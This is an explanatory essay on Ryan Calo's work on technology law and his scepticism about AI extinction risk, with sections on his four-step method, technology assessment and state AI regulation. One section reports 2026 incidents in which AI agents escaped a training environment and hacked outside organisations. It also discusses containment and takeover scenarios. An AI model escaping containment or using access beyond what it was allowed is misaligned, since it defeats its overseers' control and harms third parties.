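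Calo adds that Americans praise technology when it arrives and forget when it fails. His example is the pandemic's contact-tracing apps, which he told Hendrix were an "utter failure". That is too strong, since Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app used in England and Wales had prevented about 300,000 to 600,000 infections in its first months.

### The four steps, tried on augmented reality

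The remedy is a four-step method: define the technology, envision its effects, analyse the law and choose an intervention. Calo means it as preparation for writing an article or advising a politician, and he says it closely resembles what good scholars already do. In one of the book's worked examples, on augmented reality, he imagines a Senate aide whose boss reports that constituents are worried about the technology.

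The aide first has to decide what "it" refers to. Calo points out that augmented reality includes *Pokémon Go*, the display in a fighter pilot's helmet and the ghosts in a theme park's haunted house. Suppose the constituents mean glasses with a camera and a display. Such glasses have to lay information over what the wearer sees, but they don't have to recognise strangers' faces or send video to the manufacturer. If the aide treats face recognition and sending video as essential, the senator will face a false choice between accepting them and banning the glasses.

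Envisioning means working out who gains and who loses, including people who never bought the product. A deaf wearer might be able to read live captions of a conversation, while a stranger across the street might lose their anonymity. Calo considers this the hardest step because of the Collingridge dilemma: early on, nobody knows what a technology will do, and by the time people find out, it has users and lobbyists. He recommends tools from other fields, such as scenario planning and the study of affordances.

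Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, praises the method as systematic and teachable but finds that it relies largely on affordances, even though the book mentions feminist theory and political economy. For example, asking what the glasses let people do will reveal the captions and the loss of anonymity, but it may miss who owns the recordings and whether two or three companies will control the market.

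In the legal analysis, the aide has to state a goal, which Calo calls a normative baseline. The senator might want to restore the privacy people had before the glasses, advance an existing aim such as access for disabled people, or argue for a new balance. Someone restoring privacy might ban face recognition outright, while someone concerned with access might allow it to help blind wearers recognize friends who walk in. Calo thinks too many legal scholars recommend rules without saying what they are trying to achieve. His demand that they state a goal is probably the most useful one in the book.

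The last step is to compare the interventions and who could make them. Congress could require a visible recording light, a regulator could act against deceptive privacy promises, or the senator could decide to wait. Wu objects that the book mainly compares government action with inaction and overlooks rules that other people make. For example, Reddit moderators were among the first to regulate AI-generated posts, and a café can ban camera glasses right away.

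Wu also suggests using the method in reverse, by collecting the laws on a technology and examining what their definitions include and leave out. That approach would have suited Nevada, where the problem was the statute's wording. Neither reviewer reports any test of whether people who follow the four steps reach better conclusions than people who don't.

### Technology assessment

Calo ends the book by saying he wants far more technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects before it causes harm. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for Congress from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, just as the commercial internet was taking off. Calo wonders what the internet and AI would look like if the office had survived. He told Hendrix that the United States had abandoned the practice, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor,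 has produced technology assessments since 2002 and opened a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Assessments are also only advisory, so Congress could have ignored even excellent reports on social media.

He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, because they often discover what has gone wrong. Independent researchers found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. He complains about cease and desist letters, including one that Facebook sent to New York University, where researchers were studying political advertising on the platform.

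## What does Calo think about AI risk and AI regulation?

In January 2015 Calo signed an open letter calling for research into making AI "robust and beneficial", alongside several people whose fears about AI he would later dismiss. The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group that tries to reduce threats to humanity's survival. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also signed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a research centre on existential risk. Calo gave substantial input to the accompanying research priorities, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

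In the open letter Calo signed, the Future of Life Institute asked for AI systems that "do what we want them to do", and for research in law and economics as well as computer science. Signing it didn't commit him to believing that AI might end human life, since a lawyer worried about who pays for a driverless car's crash could support those requests as readily as Bostrom could.

### The blind spot

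By October 2016 Calo thought the more dramatic fears about AI were a distraction. In *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals, courts and lenders were already using AI, but researchers had no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had helped Calo organise that year's White House workshops.

They thought the usual responses to AI's social effects were valuable but inadequate. Companies followed the rules and fixed embarrassments as they arose, as Google did when its software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers asked future users about their values, but usually assumed the product would go ahead anyway. Commentators discussed thought experiments about machines taking over or a driverless car choosing whom to kill. The driverless car puzzle does little to help a city decide whether to spend its money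 on driverless cars or buses.

Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples is an error that nobody could find by studying the algorithm alone. A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well, except that it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital automatically put these patients in intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care.

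The article makes a good case that researchers were neglecting present harms, but it offers much less evidence that fear of a robot apocalypse was the cause. Social research is slow and expensive, and companies guard their data. These obstacles would explain much of the neglect even if Bostrom's work had no influence.

### The 2017 primer

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) set out the questions he thought lawmakers should be asking but mostly declined to answer them.

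- Justice and equity: how can society make AI work for everyone, and when may it help decide something like a prison sentence? One camera warned a Taiwanese-American blogger that she was blinking when her eyes were open.
- Use of force: what counts as "meaningful human control" of a weapon? A soldier who merely watches the machine may be there to take the blame.
- Safety and certification: if driverless cars must be safer than people, does that mean people alone or people with the latest safety equipment?
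- Privacy and power: what happens when software can work out someone's secrets from their groceries, and only a few companies have enough data to build it?
- Taxation and jobs: how will governments pay their bills if machines replace workers who pay income tax?

He also described some problems that affect all of these, including the government's lack of experts and the false picture of AI that people get from films.

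Calo called the subject "policy" instead of "ethics" because a company that ignores its own ethical code faces no definite penalty. But he doubted that a general AI law was wise, or even feasible, so early. In Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* he ruled out "some omnibus AI law" and suggested looking for the legal assumptions that AI breaks. One is that harm is foreseeable, and he gave a hypothetical counterexample of a car that fills a house with fumes.

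Calo discussed human extinction last and concluded that AI posed no such threat in the foreseeable future. He considered a machine that kills everyone on purpose, one that does so by accident, and people who use AI to end human life.

Calo found almost no support in computer science for the idea that AI would kill people deliberately, and no reason to think an intelligent machine would seek power unless someone designed it to. His example of an accident was Bostrom's AI that destroys the Earth to make paperclips. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be both primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and clever enough to outwit humanity. He worried more about malicious people, who might use AI to compromise nuclear security or crash a market, but he saw only a narrow path from such acts to extinction.

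Calo's paperclip objection is weak. Bostrom argues that ability and goals are separate, so a system could be superb at pursuing a pointless goal. Calo treats the pointless goal as a sign of a limited mind, which assumes the point in dispute. He also jokes in a footnote that Bostrom must be wrong about something, because Bostrom thinks we probably live in a simulation made by our descendants, and we will have none if AI kills everyone. But Bostrom's simulation paper includes early extinction as one of three possibilities, so the two ideas don't conflict.

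Calo also relied on AI researchers who saw no path to a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. That is no longer a good reason for calm. General-purpose models still lack many of a mouse's abilities, but they can write software and break into computer networks, which matters more for AI risk.

Calo had met established computer scientists who took some version of the doomsday scenario seriously, and he accepted that even a remote chance of it deserved some attention. His main objection was that giving it too much would leave less for other problems.

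### The argument of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, along with many technology executives. Calo replied in an essay for Undark, a science magazine. His argument rests on three premises:

1. The risk of extinction is low.
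2. Warnings about it serve the companies that give them.
3. Money and attention are finite.

He concluded that society should put present harms first. He listed error, bias, surveillance, lost jobs, inequality and AI's growing use of energy.

Calo argues in about two sentences that the risk is low. He saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or "circumvent our every effort to contain it". But Bray reports in *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced* that Calo said at a public panel that June that extinction "could happen if we're not careful".

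Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later made a fuller case for a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to transformative technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a rival species, and expect its effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Surveys of AI researchers only partly support Calo. Karanam, of University College London, read thousands of researchers' written answers about their concerns and found that existential risk was not among the ten most common. But a person can worry more about something else and still think extinction quite possible. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, which is very high for an outcome that bad.

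Calo argued that companies have a motive to discuss a hypothetical catastrophe, because doing so costs far less than fixing a biased product or compensating for lost jobs. He expected the response to extinction risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He also argued that the warnings advertise the product by implying that it is powerful enough to end the world. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. In his view, they also give politicians a reason to avoid regulation, in case China develops the technology first. He noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed the statement and also warned that his company would leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome.

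The argument still has defenders. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' talk of apocalypse a misdirection play. But a claim can be true whatever the speaker's motive for making it. Calo wrote that most of the signatories he knew were genuinely concerned, and that some were his mentors and friends. One reader commented under the essay that perhaps the executives want people to believe the warnings because they believe them too, and think no company can stop alone.

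Calo also changed how he used expertise and motive to judge warnings about AI. In 2017 he reported, as a reason for doubt, that nearly all the people predicting an AI apocalypse had never worked in the field, but in 2023 he was suspicious because so many of them did. Each point is reasonable by itself, but together they are grounds for dismissing almost anyone's warning.

Interests within the industry also differ. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic suggested that the industry should slow down, according to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. A real slowdown would cost far more than a workshop, but calling for one costs little, and a leading company might like its rivals to slow down too. The following month, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and investors in San Francisco, who profit if people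 worry less, were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

Calo anticipated the question of why society can't deal with both kinds of harm. He agreed that in theory it can, but said that in practice attention to one takes away from the other. He noted that the statement itself used the word "priority".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening news makes the public forget about bias or jobs. The experiments didn't test how senators divide their time or foundations divide their budgets, where attention and money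 really are limited.

Finite attention also doesn't determine what should come first. A small chance of everyone dying might deserve a large share of the effort, depending on how small it is and whether the effort would help. Calo's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his premise that the risk is low, which is the premise he did least to defend.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations, in OpenAI's case after escaping a training environment. That September UW News asked Calo how alarming he found this.

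He first raised the timing, wondering whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. He then said, "But yes — this sort of emergent behavior is concerning."

This repeats the argument about marketing, and it is only a suspicion. According to UW News, OpenAI made its announcement before Anthropic did, so OpenAI can't have been copying Anthropic's disclosure, although Anthropic staff had talked about catastrophe for years. A company that admits its software broke into someone else's network also exposes itself to lawsuits and investigations, so such an admission would be a risky way to advertise.

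His concern is more interesting because in 2023 he saw no obvious path to an AI that escapes containment. Read strictly, his claim still holds, since he was writing about a machine that defeats every effort to contain it, and these agents defeated only some. The episode also doesn't show that AI is about to kill anyone. But the agents got out and did damage without any hostile intent, and it is now much harder to say that there is no obvious path. His word "emergent" comes from his 2015 article on robots, which prepared him for the incidents better than the Undark essay did.

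His colleagues disagreed about what the hacks meant. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, blamed companies for running complex systems without standard safeguards. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said outsiders knew too little about "the cage the beast was in" to judge the wider risk. Chirag Shah, who had sat on the 2023 panel with Calo, partly agreed that the big laboratories were spreading fear to distract people, but also thought the security threat was real and could be more devastating than the other harms.

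Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had a similar dispute with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed over whether the OpenAI breakout was rogue AI or human error. The distinction matters less than it first appears, because if an ordinary mistake can let the agents out, containment depends on nobody making one. They did agree that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

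### What Calo wants government to do

Calo shares the distrust of self-regulation, and most of his proposals would be useful whichever side is right about extinction. The exception is privacy, where his main concern is harm to consumers. He told the Senate in July 2024 that a federal privacy law was "long overdue" and that AI "threatens to turn a bad situation into a dire one", according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Urge Congress to Pass AI Privacy Legislation*. He wanted the law to protect personal information and set guidelines for businesses that build or use AI, according to the University of Washington School of Law's *Professor Ryan Calo Speaks Before U.S. Senate* (2024).

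In the primer, Calo explains why AI makes the problem worse. American privacy rules often rely on people deciding what to share, but someone who reveals where they had lunch can't know what a program will infer from that and many other details. The police can benefit too, because courts had given people little protection for records they hand to a phone company, in addition to the gaps in the Fourth Amendment that Calo had described in his drone essay. Better tools might help consumers, but Calo doubted that consumers could win a technological arms race against large companies.

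According to the R Street Institute's *The U.S. Senate Takes a Swing at Data Privacy and AI*, many senators at the 2024 hearing supported the American Privacy Rights Act, but Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, did not. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Calo also wants to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. In his interview with Hendrix, he credited them with exposing Cambridge Analytica, the firm that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. In the primer, he identified three laws that can hinder them. Trade secret law can keep a defendant from examining the software that scored him. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, can create legal risk for researchers who collect data from a website without permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks, which an independent tester may have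 to do. Companies have fair reasons to want some protection, since a thief can claim to be a researcher. But Smith's complaint about the cage shows the problem with making outsiders rely on a company's own account of an accident.

More expertise in government, which Calo has sought since he proposed the robotics commission, would help for the same reason. In the primer he also pointed out that governments, as large customers, could demand better privacy and security in the AI they buy without passing new laws.

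### Should states be free to regulate AI?

Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, argue that online AI services cross state lines and that following fifty sets of rules could be expensive, especially for a small company without a legal department. A large state such as California can also end up setting the rules for everyone, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. Supporters add that complying with different state laws would slow the United States down in its competition with China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the related argument that privacy needs a national law so that people have equal protection everywhere.

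In March 2026, UW News asked Calo about the federal government's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. He said that if he wanted to sabotage American innovation, he would cut basic research, drive away talented foreigners and remove "non-existent hurdles" to AI. He thought there was almost no AI regulation to remove. Colorado and Texas had laws on managing risk, and some states had rules on particular problems such as deepfakes. China has AI laws too, so he found it senseless to abolish the few American ones in the name of competing with it. He wanted the states to serve as laboratories, trying out different laws and learning from each other, which he noted used to be a conservative idea.

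Calo is right that a rule can help innovation, for instance by making people feel safe enough to buy a product. But his point that few laws exist doesn't fully answer companies that fear many more are coming. State lawmakers introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, though most never passed. His comparison of states to laboratories also has a weakness. A company may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, in which case the other states aren't really running their own experiments.

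Calo's support for state laws is compatible with his call for a federal privacy law if Congress sets a minimum and lets states go further. Business groups, by contrast, generally want a national standard that replaces state rules.

Calo told UW News that the President has no power to "boss the states around" and that Congress had considered preemption and declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look at withholding some federal funds from states with such laws. An order like that can pressure states but can't repeal their laws. In late 2026 a general federal override of state AI laws was still a proposal before Congress.
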